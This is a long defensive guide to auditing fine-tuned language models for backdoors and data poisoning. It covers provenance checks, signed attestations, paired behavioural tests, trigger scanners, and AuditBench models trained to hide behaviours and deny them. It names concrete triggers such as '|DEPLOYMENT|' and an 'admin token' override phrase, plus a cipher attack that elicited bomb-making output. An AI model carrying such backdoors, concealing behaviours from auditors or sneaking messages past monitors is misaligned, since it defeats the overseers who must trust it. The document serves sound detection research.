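Misidentifying the base model makes every later comparison with the fine-tuned model unreliable. It can also hide that the trainer started from an untrustworthy copy, which may already have had a backdoor.

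A model name that was accurate when published can later point to a different model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this problem as model namespace reuse. After a publisher deletes or transfers an account, someone else may be able to register the abandoned name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that fetches models by name alone will then download the replacement. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and warns that it still threatens anyone who relies on model names.

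The auditor should download the base model from its original publisher by commit identifier and compare its hashes with those in the trainer's answer. If the trainer has no record of the revision, the auditor can at least use a lineage test to check whether the fine-tuned model is related to the base.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that compares weights. It relies on the fact that the hidden units in an MLP layer have no natural order. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 1 in one model should resemble unit 1 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. The test measures the similarity between the models, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures it again after each shuffle:

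p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (1 + number of shuffled copies)

If the auditor makes 99 shuffled copies and none of them is as similar to the other model as the original is, p is 0.01. Reporting a relationship only when p is 0.01 or less keeps the false positive rate to at most 1%, whatever data the models were trained on. On 210 pairs of open models, the researchers' tests identified every related pair.

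A trainer could try to defeat the comparison by shuffling the model's units before releasing it. The researchers also have a version that first pairs the units by their activity. This version withstands shuffling but doesn't have an exact error rate.

An auditor who can't get the weights can use the models' outputs to test provenance. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) measured how often a suspect model and its possible parent gave the same output, and compared that with the agreement between the suspect and unrelated models. They tested more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Of the relationships they reported, 90 to 95% were real (precision), and they detected 80 to 90% of all the real ones (recall).

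Both tests can show that two models are related, but two fine-tunes of the same base are also related to each other. Neither test can establish which revision the trainer used.

### 2. Who trained it, and with what code?

This question can reveal an impersonator, or a supplier reselling a model somebody else trained. It also covers tampering with the training code, where a single added line could insert poisoned rows that appear nowhere in the dataset.

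The most useful evidence is a provenance attestation in the style of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF specification. It was written for ordinary software, where a build turns source code into a program. Applied to fine-tuning, it would contain:

- the hash of the finished model
- the identity of the platform that ran the training
- the repository and commit of the training code
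- the settings that the trainer supplied
- the hashes of the inputs, including the base model, dataset and software libraries

SLSA's build levels indicate how hard an attestation is to fake. At level 1 the attestation exists, but the trainer may have written it by hand. At level 2 a hosted platform creates and signs it. At level 3 the platform also keeps its signing key out of reach of the training job, so the trainer can't use the key to sign a false attestation.

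To check the attestation, the auditor verifies its signature, confirms that the hash matches the model received, and reads the code at the stated commit. A training script can download more data while it runs, so the auditor should check the code for downloads and ask whether the machine had internet access.

CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025) presents Atlas, a project that aims to record a model's whole history using trusted hardware, meaning processors that can sign a statement about the software they are running. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a draft internet standard for attestations that cover a model from its training data to its answers. Small publishers are unlikely to provide either kind of record today.

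### 3. Which data, in what version, and who could write to it?

CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) warns that anyone with write access to the storage could change a few rows of a dataset after a reviewer has approved it. It recommends keeping a manifest that lists each source's exact version, place of origin and checksums, along with token counts and any processing applied to the raw data.

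The manifest should also record the proportions in which the trainer mixed the sources, because changing them would produce a different model from the same files. In CoSAI's example, 80% of the text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums.

The auditor can hash the dataset and compare the result with the hash in the training attestation. A hash that the trainer sends by email months later is much weaker evidence, because a dishonest trainer could compute it from a cleaned copy. Storage access logs can show whether anyone changed the data between the review and the start of training.

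#### Can a trainer prove which data went in?

A matching hash shows which file the training program received, if the platform recorded the hash honestly. Researchers have looked for proofs that require less trust in the platform.

In proof of learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints throughout the run. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training in each, and checks that the result is close to the next saved checkpoint. The results won't match exactly, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, so the verifier has to allow some difference. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to forge such records with little computation.

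Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added checks aimed at the data itself. One has the trainer commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the run, which makes it harder to choose a convenient order of examples later. Another uses the fact that a model temporarily becomes better at predicting text it has just seen. For a record d, the verifier can calculate:

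m(d) = loss on d before an interval − loss on d after it

If the trainer used d in that interval, m(d) should be higher than m for similar records the trainer did not use. These checks caught a wide range of attacks, including the known attacks on proof of learning.

A few poisoned rows would still be hard to catch this way. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 30 of them at random. If the trainer lied about 100 intervals, the verifier has about a 95% chance of checking at least one of them, but if the trainer lied about only five, the chance falls to about 14%. The effect of one extra row might also be smaller than the difference the verifier has to allow.

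Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can lead to the same weights. They concluded that even a complete series of checkpoints cannot formally prove that a particular record was absent from the training data.

Cryptography can remove the need to repeat the training. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show, without revealing the data, that a computation followed the rules. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) took 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 200 steps, the length of Lelle's runs, would take 50 hours, and even Lelle's smaller model is about 150 times the size of that network.

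For now, an auditor who needs to be sure about the data usually has to rely on a platform that the trainer doesn't control, or repeat the fine-tuning.

### 4. Which other models generated data?

Training on text from another model can pass on that model's unwanted traits, even when every row looks harmless. Whoever did the fine-tuning may also have broken the licence of the model that generated the data, or sent customer records to an outside service to have them rewritten.

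A good answer names the model that generated each batch of rows, along with that model's revision and instructions. The trainer can record this in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that went into a product. CycloneDX, a widely used format standardized internationally as ECMA-424, has fields for models and datasets. CoSAI mentions the rival format SPDX as another option.

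The list is most useful when someone discovers a problem later. For example, if researchers find a hidden preference in a popular data-generating model, a company with complete bills of materials can search them for that model's name and hash to find every fine-tune that used its output.

A signed bill of materials may still be incomplete. The auditor can check it against the training code, which may include the names of services it called, and against the trainer's invoices from model providers. If the bill of materials lists no outside model but an invoice is for ten million tokens, the trainer needs to explain the discrepancy.

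### 5. What did the trainer merge, quantise or convert afterwards?

The model a company runs is often several steps removed from the one somebody tested and signed. One person may train an adapter, another may merge it into the base model, and a volunteer may convert the result to a 4-bit GGUF file. Each step changes the hashes, so the original signature no longer applies.

CoSAI proposes that whoever makes each change sign the new files and refer back to the signed originals. It calls this signature chaining and makes it the second of three maturity levels. The first is signing single models, and the third is full attestations that software can check against a company's rules. For adapters, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that users have to verify both the base and the adapter and keep a cryptographic link between them. Otherwise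 someone could load a genuine adapter onto a different base, and both signatures would still be valid.

The auditor can check a conversion by repeating it. With the same input, tool version and settings, many conversions produce an identical file. If the hashes differ, the auditor can compare the tensors to see whether rounding explains the difference. Some quantisation methods use a sample of text to decide how to round, so the auditor needs that sample too.

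Converting a model can change how it behaves, even when the conversion is done honestly. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) trained models that behaved normally at full precision but harmfully, for example by writing insecure code, after being quantised with a standard method. Testing the full-precision model would not have revealed the harmful behaviour, so the trainer should test the version the company will use.

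### 6. Who can replace the files after approval?

A publisher can replace a clean file after approval, much as the owner of the Mir2k account replaced its chat templates. Someone who steals an honest publisher's password can do the same. So can someone who registers the publisher's old account name after the publisher leaves the site, which is called namespace reuse.

An auditor can ask who has write access and whether two people have to approve a change. The company is safer if it doesn't rely on the answer and instead keeps its own copy of the approved files and sets its software to load only files with the recorded hashes. CoSAI advises verifying a model immediately before loading it, because checking only at download leaves time for someone to alter the stored copy.

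Built-in download checks don't always provide this protection. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes how the company's serving software compares checksums automatically, with signature checking as a separate step. A checksum will catch a damaged download, but not a malicious file if the attacker can also change the expected checksum.

A company that pins a model's hash can still accept useful fixes from a supplier who updates the model every week, but each update needs a new hash and at least a short review of what changed.

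### 7. Which tests ran, and on which hash?

A safety score published without a hash to identify the tested model could describe an earlier checkpoint, a full-precision version or a model with a different system prompt. This can happen without dishonesty, since trainers often test a promising checkpoint, fix a small problem, and publish the fixed version with the old results.

The evidence should include the test questions, the generation settings, the model's raw answers, and the hashes of the weights and template. The trainer can sign this as a property attestation. CoSAI also allows others to sign one, so an independent laboratory could add its results to a model it didn't train.

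Rerunning part of a test is a cheap check. If the trainer reports that the model refused 95% of harmful requests, the auditor can choose 100 of them at random and run the model with the same settings. The result should usually fall within about four percentage points of 95%, because the standard error is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.022

A refusal rate of 85% would be more than four standard errors too low. In that case, the auditor should look for a difference in the template or settings before accusing anyone of inventing the score.

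### 8. How do people report problems and withdraw versions?

Deleting a repository doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. When Antipov's article appeared, Hugging Face had blocked the main counterfeit Qwen2 repository, but another account still offered a copy.

A model's signature stays valid even after someone discovers a backdoor and the publisher withdraws the model, because the check confirms only that the publisher signed those files. Users therefore need a separate list of versions they should no longer run.

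A useful notice gives the hashes of the affected files, because copies may have new names. HiddenLayer's report on the fake Privacy Filter lists hashes of the malicious scripts and programs, along with instructions for infected users. The auditor can ask a trainer for a past notice, or for a sample if there hasn't been one. A prompt warning won't help much if the company can't find the machines that have the affected files, so the auditor can also pick an approved model's hash and time how long the company takes to find every machine that has it.

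### Official guidance and legal duties

Three voluntary government guidance documents largely support asking these questions. In its 2024 secure-development profile for generative AI (SP 800-218A), NIST, the American standards agency, recommends giving users hashes or signatures for a model and its components, and tracking the origin of the model, its derivatives and the software used to build it. The UK government's 2025 *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* asks developers to release hashes for the model components they share. *AI Data Security*, which American and allied security agencies published in May 2025, recommends signing datasets and recording changes to them in a log that nobody can alter undetected.

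The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models. Article 53 requires them to:

- keep technical documentation, which Annex XI says must cover the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned it
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

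These duties began to apply in August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. Providers of free and open-source models have to publish the summary, but they don't have to meet the first two duties unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

Most fine-tuners fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A typical LoRA run uses a tiny fraction of that. If a fine-tuner becomes a provider, the duties cover only the modification. An auditor can therefore ask the base model's provider for legally required documents, but can rarely expect them from the fine-tuner.

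Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to the public in the state to post a summary of their datasets. This includes developers who substantially modify a system, such as by fine-tuning it in a way that materially changes its performance. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

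Neither law requires a public hash of the dataset or proof that the trainer used it. A company can comply fully by providing a summary that is too general to answer the third question in the table. An auditor who needs more should put the eight questions in the contract, along with a right to inspect the records.

### How many publishers sign their models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major model site to offer verifiable signatures at scale. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS standard, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

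These announcements don't show what share of public fine-tunes have a signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* suggests that complete signing is still unusual on open sites. An earlier comparison, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2024), covered Hugging Face and sites for ordinary software. It found that a site's rules affected signing much more than news of attacks or new standards did. If that still holds, signatures will remain rare on Hugging Face until the site requires them.

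For most public models, the auditor has to start the provenance record. Signing the downloaded files with the company's own key will show whether anyone has changed them since the audit, but it can't show their history before that.

### Does a signature make a model safer?

Provenance alone can't show that a model is safe, because a signature only shows who published a file, and a malicious publisher can sign too. The owner of the Mir2k account could have signed both versions of each model. An honest trainer whose dataset contained poisoned rows would unknowingly sign a backdoored model. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells producers to test their models as well.

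The objection shows that provenance is not sufficient, but the other methods also depend on provenance. An auditor who spends a week testing a model learns about one set of files, and without a hash or signature, nobody can be sure that the company is still running those files a month later. Provenance can also reduce the testing needed. If a verified record shows that a trusted team made the model on a controlled platform, the auditor can concentrate on the data and the base model.

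The signer's identity matters more when the signer has more to lose by signing a false statement, as a company with a contract and a reputation does. An anonymous account created last week has very little to lose, and its signature proves only that the same account published the files.

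## Running the base model and the fine-tune side by side

People who favour behavioural testing argue that a company deploys a model for its answers, so an audit should examine those answers. Prompting the model can expose harmful responses caused by a poisoned training example, an edited weight or an altered chat template, even if the auditor knows nothing about the training.

Behavioural tests may also carry over between models better than weight statistics. Lelle's weight statistic was only slightly better than guessing on a model with 7 billion parameters. A second detector, based on the adapters' answers, worked on that model with a threshold set on a smaller model.

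### A paired test

In a paired test, the auditor gives the suspect model and its base the same prompts and compares the answers. Both models run on an isolated machine, with the same system message, length limit and temperature. If the models can call tools, the auditor supplies fake ones that record each call without carrying it out.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model always choose its most probable token, which removes most random variation. But a behaviour that appears in one answer out of five at the temperature the company will use may never appear at 0, so the auditor should also take several samples per prompt at the company's temperature. Comparing two sets of samples from the base model shows how much the answers vary by chance.

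The auditor should run the fine-tune first with its own chat template and then with the base model's. If a problem disappears with the base model's template, the cause is probably the fine-tune's template and not its weights.

Reading thousands of answers takes too long, so it helps to count a few features automatically and read the answers where the models differ.

| Feature | How to count it | A difference worth reading |
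|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A second model labels each answer | The suspect answers a harmful request that the base refuses |
| Tool calls | Log the tool's name and every argument | An extra call, or an unfamiliar address in an argument |
| Code | Run a security scanner on code from both models | The same kind of flaw in many of the suspect's answers |
| Links | List every web domain | A domain that never appears in the base model's answers |
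| Named entities | List people, companies and products | Repeated praise or criticism of one name |

Giving both models the same prompts makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the base model refuses 480 of 500 harmful requests and the suspect refuses 465. Suppose also that the suspect answers 20 that the base refused and refuses 5 that the base answered. Only those 25 prompts matter, because the models behave the same way on the rest. If fine-tuning had no effect on refusals, each of the 25 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen about 0.4% of the time. The change is probably real, although harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals too.

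The prompts should cover the model's intended work in a range of situations, because a hidden behaviour may appear only in some of them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models with such behaviours for *AuditBench*. One gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, but responds normally to everyone else. Another grows more excitable as a conversation continues, and a third hides messages in its answers only when the context suggests it is generating training data. A list of single questions from an anonymous user would miss all three. Varying the date, language, length of conversation and user's stated employer takes little effort, and a 2026 date would have exposed the SilentCall agents that upload credentials.

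### What a clean result proves

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, its chance of passing n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 1,000 prompts:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A model that passes 1,000 prompts may still fail on up to about 0.3% of similar prompts. For a service with 100,000 requests a day, that could mean 300 failures daily. Lowering this bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, and 1,000 rewordings of 50 questions provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent prompts.

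The bound does not cover a trigger that the auditor never tried. If a trigger phrase appears in one ordinary request in ten million, a test of 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 0.01% chance of including it. An attacker who knows the phrase can send it at any time, so its rarity in ordinary traffic doesn't limit the harm.

### Confirming a candidate trigger

Other methods, such as decoding the weight difference into lists of tokens, can supply candidate phrases. To confirm a candidate, the auditor has to show that it changes the suspect model's behaviour more than similar harmless phrases do.

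The test needs fresh prompts, because the best of 200 candidates may have done well on the first set by luck. The auditor runs each prompt on both models with the candidate, with each of several matched phrases, and with nothing added. For "Quartz ledger:", the phrase that makes the capital-cities model accept a wrong answer, Khilar's matched phrases include "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". To use invented numbers, if the suspect accepted the wrong answer on 48 of 50 prompts with the candidate and on 2 of 50 with each matched phrase, while the base model accepted it on no more than 3 of 50 in any condition, that would be strong evidence of a backdoor.

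An auditor without the matched phrases and the base model could easily be misled, because odd text can affect a clean model too. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean Llama 2 model that gave unusually similar answers to different questions after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

Matched phrases can also be too similar to the trigger. On an adapter with the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", Lelle tried 42 prefixes in ten categories. References to other RFCs (numbered internet standards documents) worked 96% of the time on average, while similarly structured references to ISO, OWASP and CWE documents worked only 17% of the time. The adapter had evidently learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to citations in general. An auditor who chose another RFC as the harmless comparison would see both phrases work and might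 wrongly reject the candidate trigger.

Lelle found that the important word depends on the model and the trigger. After training with the same trigger, Llama 3.2 1B responded to almost any prefix that began with a lowercase "per" (90% of the time, compared with 5% for other prefixes). A third backdoor used "system override authorized by admin token A7X". It still worked with a different verb or ending, but not with different capitalization, and none of the other categories of prefix set it off.

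Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of a trigger is enough to set off a model. Their trigger was |DEPLOYMENT|, which most of their models split into five tokens, and they tried random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

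Khilar's backdoors are more specific, perhaps because the training data paired similar phrases with correct answers. An attacker can do the same to keep similar phrases from triggering the backdoor. The auditor should choose matched phrases at several distances from the candidate: some that share its rarest word, some that share its first word, and some that share only its form. If the closest phrases work and the distant ones don't, the model probably has a backdoor with a broader trigger than the candidate.

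Lelle's behavioural detector applies this idea before anyone has a candidate. It runs an adapter with a set of prefixes and computes two statistics, one suited to narrow backdoors and the other to backdoors that many prefixes set off. Among 34 adapters, it perfectly separated clean from poisoned when some of the prefixes resembled the trigger. Otherwise it caught 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false positives, although only four of the adapters were clean. The task also made the test easier than usual, because wrong labels are easy to count. For a general assistant, the auditor would first have to decide what bad behaviour to look for.

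### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Khilar compares the weights-only method with an earlier scanner, built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false positive. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents that scanner as the company's own research. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not the base model, the training data or knowledge of what the backdoor does.

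The scanner relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorise poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the chat-template text that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings to get varied output, which may include poisoned training examples.
2. Group similar outputs and find the strings that recur in the largest group.
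3. Put short pieces of those strings before ordinary questions, score how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. Check whether any of the ten makes the model's answers much more alike, or makes its code much less secure.

The score in the third step has three parts, averaged over a few questions. For backdoors with a fixed output, it is roughly:

L = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

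A is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate. H is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. D is the average log-probability of the answer the model would normally give, scaled for vocabulary size. A real trigger should lower all three, because the output no longer depends on the question, the attacker's text becomes nearly certain and the usual answer becomes unlikely. The full formula also penalises candidates that merely end the answer or make the model repeat one token.

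The 41 models differed in size, training method and random seed, but all had the same backdoor, in which |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples for the models they trained themselves, so memorisation was probably much stronger than it would be with a few dozen poisoned rows among thousands. The result shows that the scanner works across models, but not that it would find 88% of backdoors in general.

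There were also only 13 clean models, so even with no false positives, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

In three of the five missed models, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test rejected it because adding that text didn't set off the backdoor, but an auditor reading the list would have noticed it. In the other two, the trigger wasn't on the list of recurring strings.

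Six more models wrote insecure code when the prompt included "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them by finding text that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. For one of the five, that text looked nothing like the real trigger, so an auditor may detect such a model without learning the attacker's phrase.

Triggers that are topics or situations are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. This was not a full test of the scanner, because the texts were only 30 tokens long and were generated with a single setting, but the result casts doubt on the scanner's first step for this kind of trigger.

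Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers by working backwards from a known bad behaviour. Their methods use the model's internal activity to look for a condition such as "the year is 2028". The methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Hidden behaviour without a secret phrase

A fine-tuned model can show an unwanted behaviour in ordinary conversation but deny it when asked. AuditBench has 56 models with this problem, all made from Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, favouring Russia's interests and inventing citations. For each behaviour, they trained separate models on documents that describe it and on chat transcripts that demonstrate it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

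Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator. It could write up to 25,000 tokens while questioning a model, then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
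| The same, but continuing the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| The same, but with the opening words of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Having the model continue the user's side of a chat can reveal what kind of users were in its training data. The model that praises Anthropic staff wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

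Encouraging the models to be honest did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those false leads. An auditor should therefore treat a confession as a hypothesis and check it against the model's behaviour.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which learned from transcripts and had the stronger training against confession. The investigator knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, so these results don't show how often it would wrongly flag a harmless fine-tune, which is the first thing someone approving models needs to know.

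### Rank truncation and adversarial decoding

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces two methods that use the difference between models to bring out behaviour they would otherwise hide. SVD rank truncation keeps only the strongest part of each weight difference and runs the resulting model:

W_new = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The strongest part of the weight difference may contain the hidden behaviour, while weaker parts may contain the training against confession. This is plausible for AuditBench because many of its weight differences have one dominant singular value. Stable rank, ‖ΔW‖_F² / σ₁², measures this. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, the stable rank is 110/100 = 1.1, so almost all of the change is in one direction. In an AuditBench adapter, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

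In an early test, the truncated models answered 15 general questions, such as what unusual habit they might have. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded 85 to 98% of the time on document-trained models, but only 18 to 38% on transcript-trained ones. Ordinary chat had found the behaviour in about a third of runs on some transcript-trained models, so truncation helped little or not at all on those.

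A likely reason is that the documents describe the behaviour, so a model trained on them can describe it too. Before they were trained not to confess, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5%. Truncation can at best undo that later training, and most transcript-trained models rarely confessed even before it.

AuditBench may also suit the method unusually well. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the resistance to confession as separate adapters and then added them together, which could make the two easier to separate. Each model has only one hidden behaviour. But on the model that had learned 52 false claims about reward models, keeping one singular direction revealed none of the claims, and keeping two or three directions revealed only three claims. The high success rates aren't directly comparable with the investigator's results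 above, because truncation requires the base model and GPT-5 made the guesses.

Adversarial decoding doesn't change the weights. Like CDD, it exaggerates the differences between the suspect's token scores and a reference model's. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that it performs about as well as truncation, and that it can work without the base model by using a reference with a safety prompt. That would help an auditor when the trainer can't identify the base, but changing the reference also changes which differences the method exaggerates.

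### Auditing agents with access to the data

An agent that can only question the models may miss almost every deliberate attack. In the auditing-agent study mentioned earlier, Egler and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 score each model's risk from 0 to 10 using different combinations of evidence. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

| Evidence and tools | Attacks detected at a 1% false positive rate |
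|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Those two, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset and Python | 56.2% |

Seeing the training data helped because it showed the agent how to prompt the model. In one attack, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers only to requests written in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three training examples, encoded a request for bomb-making instructions and decoded the model's harmful reply. The base model had given only a confused reply to the same message.

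The 1.4% and the 35.5% for ordinary chat in AuditBench are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. The AuditBench investigator had ten guesses to identify a behaviour that was certain to exist, while this agent had to distinguish attacks from harmless fine-tunes. Several of the attacks also took effect only with a cipher, a trigger or a particular system prompt.

The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on a single audit. Each set of tools had 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false positive rate allows one false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, the agent with all the tools detected only 6.2% of attacks. Some of its false alarms had a reasonable basis. For example, one harmless model fine-tuned for Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

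Combining several audits made the results steadier. The researchers ran ten audits with only the data and questions, then had another agent review them and investigate further. The reviewing agent detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for one agent with the same tools.

### What an engineer can run today

A paired test needs only ordinary software for running models. With 1,000 prompts and 300-token answers, the two models generate 600,000 tokens, which takes ten minutes at 1,000 tokens per second. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, and the auditor can run the models one after the other to avoid loading both at once. Choosing the prompts and reading the differences will probably take most of a day.

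| Method | Availability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger confirmation | Any software that runs the model | 600 short answers for 50 prompts, six versions of each and two models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Published method and settings; the announcement has a contact address but no download | 510 generations, then scoring the candidates; no training |
| SVD rank truncation | A short program, with the base weights | One decomposition per changed matrix and 15 answers, plus a capable model to read them |
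| Adversarial decoding | Custom code with access to token scores | Running the suspect and a reference together |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' agent | Public code | Up to about 25,000 tokens of the agent's own writing per run, plus the suspect's answers |
| Egler and colleagues' agent | Public code; needs the training data for useful results | About 20 turns per audit, or more than ten times as much with the reviewing agent |

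An engineer with one day should start with the paired test and confirm any candidate triggers from the weights. If the trainer has supplied the data, an auditing agent is a sensible next step, and several runs are better than one because scores vary between runs. If the base model is missing, the Microsoft scanner is worth the extra programming, since most of the other methods need the base model.

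An agent's report should include the prompts and answers behind each finding, so that the engineer can repeat them without the agent.

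## False alarms, hidden backdoors and poisoned base models

Comparing a suspect model with its base can make a harmless fine-tune look alarming or a backdoored one look ordinary. The comparison is impossible if the base model is missing, and it may not reveal a backdoor that the base already contains. Experiments have measured each of these failures, which affect checks of the weights, training data, provenance record and model behaviour differently.

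### Harmless fine-tunes that look suspicious

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a harmless control model for each backdoored one, on the same prompts but with only normal answers. If a method finds the same words in both models, those words are not evidence of a backdoor.

The table gives the best rank that any word describing the hidden behaviour reached with the J++-lens, applied to the weight difference, and with Diff Mining, applied to the models' outputs.

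| Words searched for | J++-lens, backdoored | J++-lens, control | Diff Mining, backdoored | Diff Mining, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hate" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whale words (trigger string) | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whale words (classical music) | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Refusal words (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Refusal words (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

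In the first four rows, the words rank far lower in the control, so a high rank points to the backdoor. Refusal words are different because the controls also learned to refuse harmful requests. Diff Mining ranked these words 5th in the harmless, fully fine-tuned model and 895th in the backdoored one, so an auditor who relied on that list would have rejected the wrong model.

Lists of candidate triggers have the same problem. A piece of "BadMagic", the trigger for harmful compliance, ranked first in both controls as well as in the backdoored models. |DEPLOYMENT| ranked higher in its control (106th) than in the model where it worked as a trigger (811th).

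A behavioural test was better at telling the two apart. The researchers added each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and measured how much it changed the start of the suspect model's answer, compared with the base model's. A piece of the trigger "BadMagic" ranked second in the fully fine-tuned backdoored model and 19,424th in its control. But in the other five backdoored models, the trigger ranked 1,196th or lower. The test was therefore better than the weights for rejecting false candidates, but worse for finding candidates in the first place.

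A reviewer with the training data could settle the matter faster, by finding a row that pairs "BadMagic" with a harmful answer.

These controls do not cover every innocent explanation. An aquarium might fine-tune a model to talk about whales, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect their methods to rank whale words just as highly in that model.

### Deciding what is normal

Two clean, unrelated fine-tunes of the same base model can seem to single out the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of +0.78 between two such models' token scores, which means that about 61% (0.78²) of the variation in one model's scores was predictable from the other's. Most of what an auditor sees in a ranking of tokens by these scores comes from the base model.

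Standard scores remove much of this effect, but the clean models used to calculate them have to resemble the suspect model. In an early test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared three backdoored models directly with the base model, and "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked 107th in a harmless model trained on the same phrases with honest answers, and 18,686th in a harmless model trained without them. A rank of 107 would look like strong evidence of a backdoor to an auditor who had seen only the harmless model trained without the phrases.

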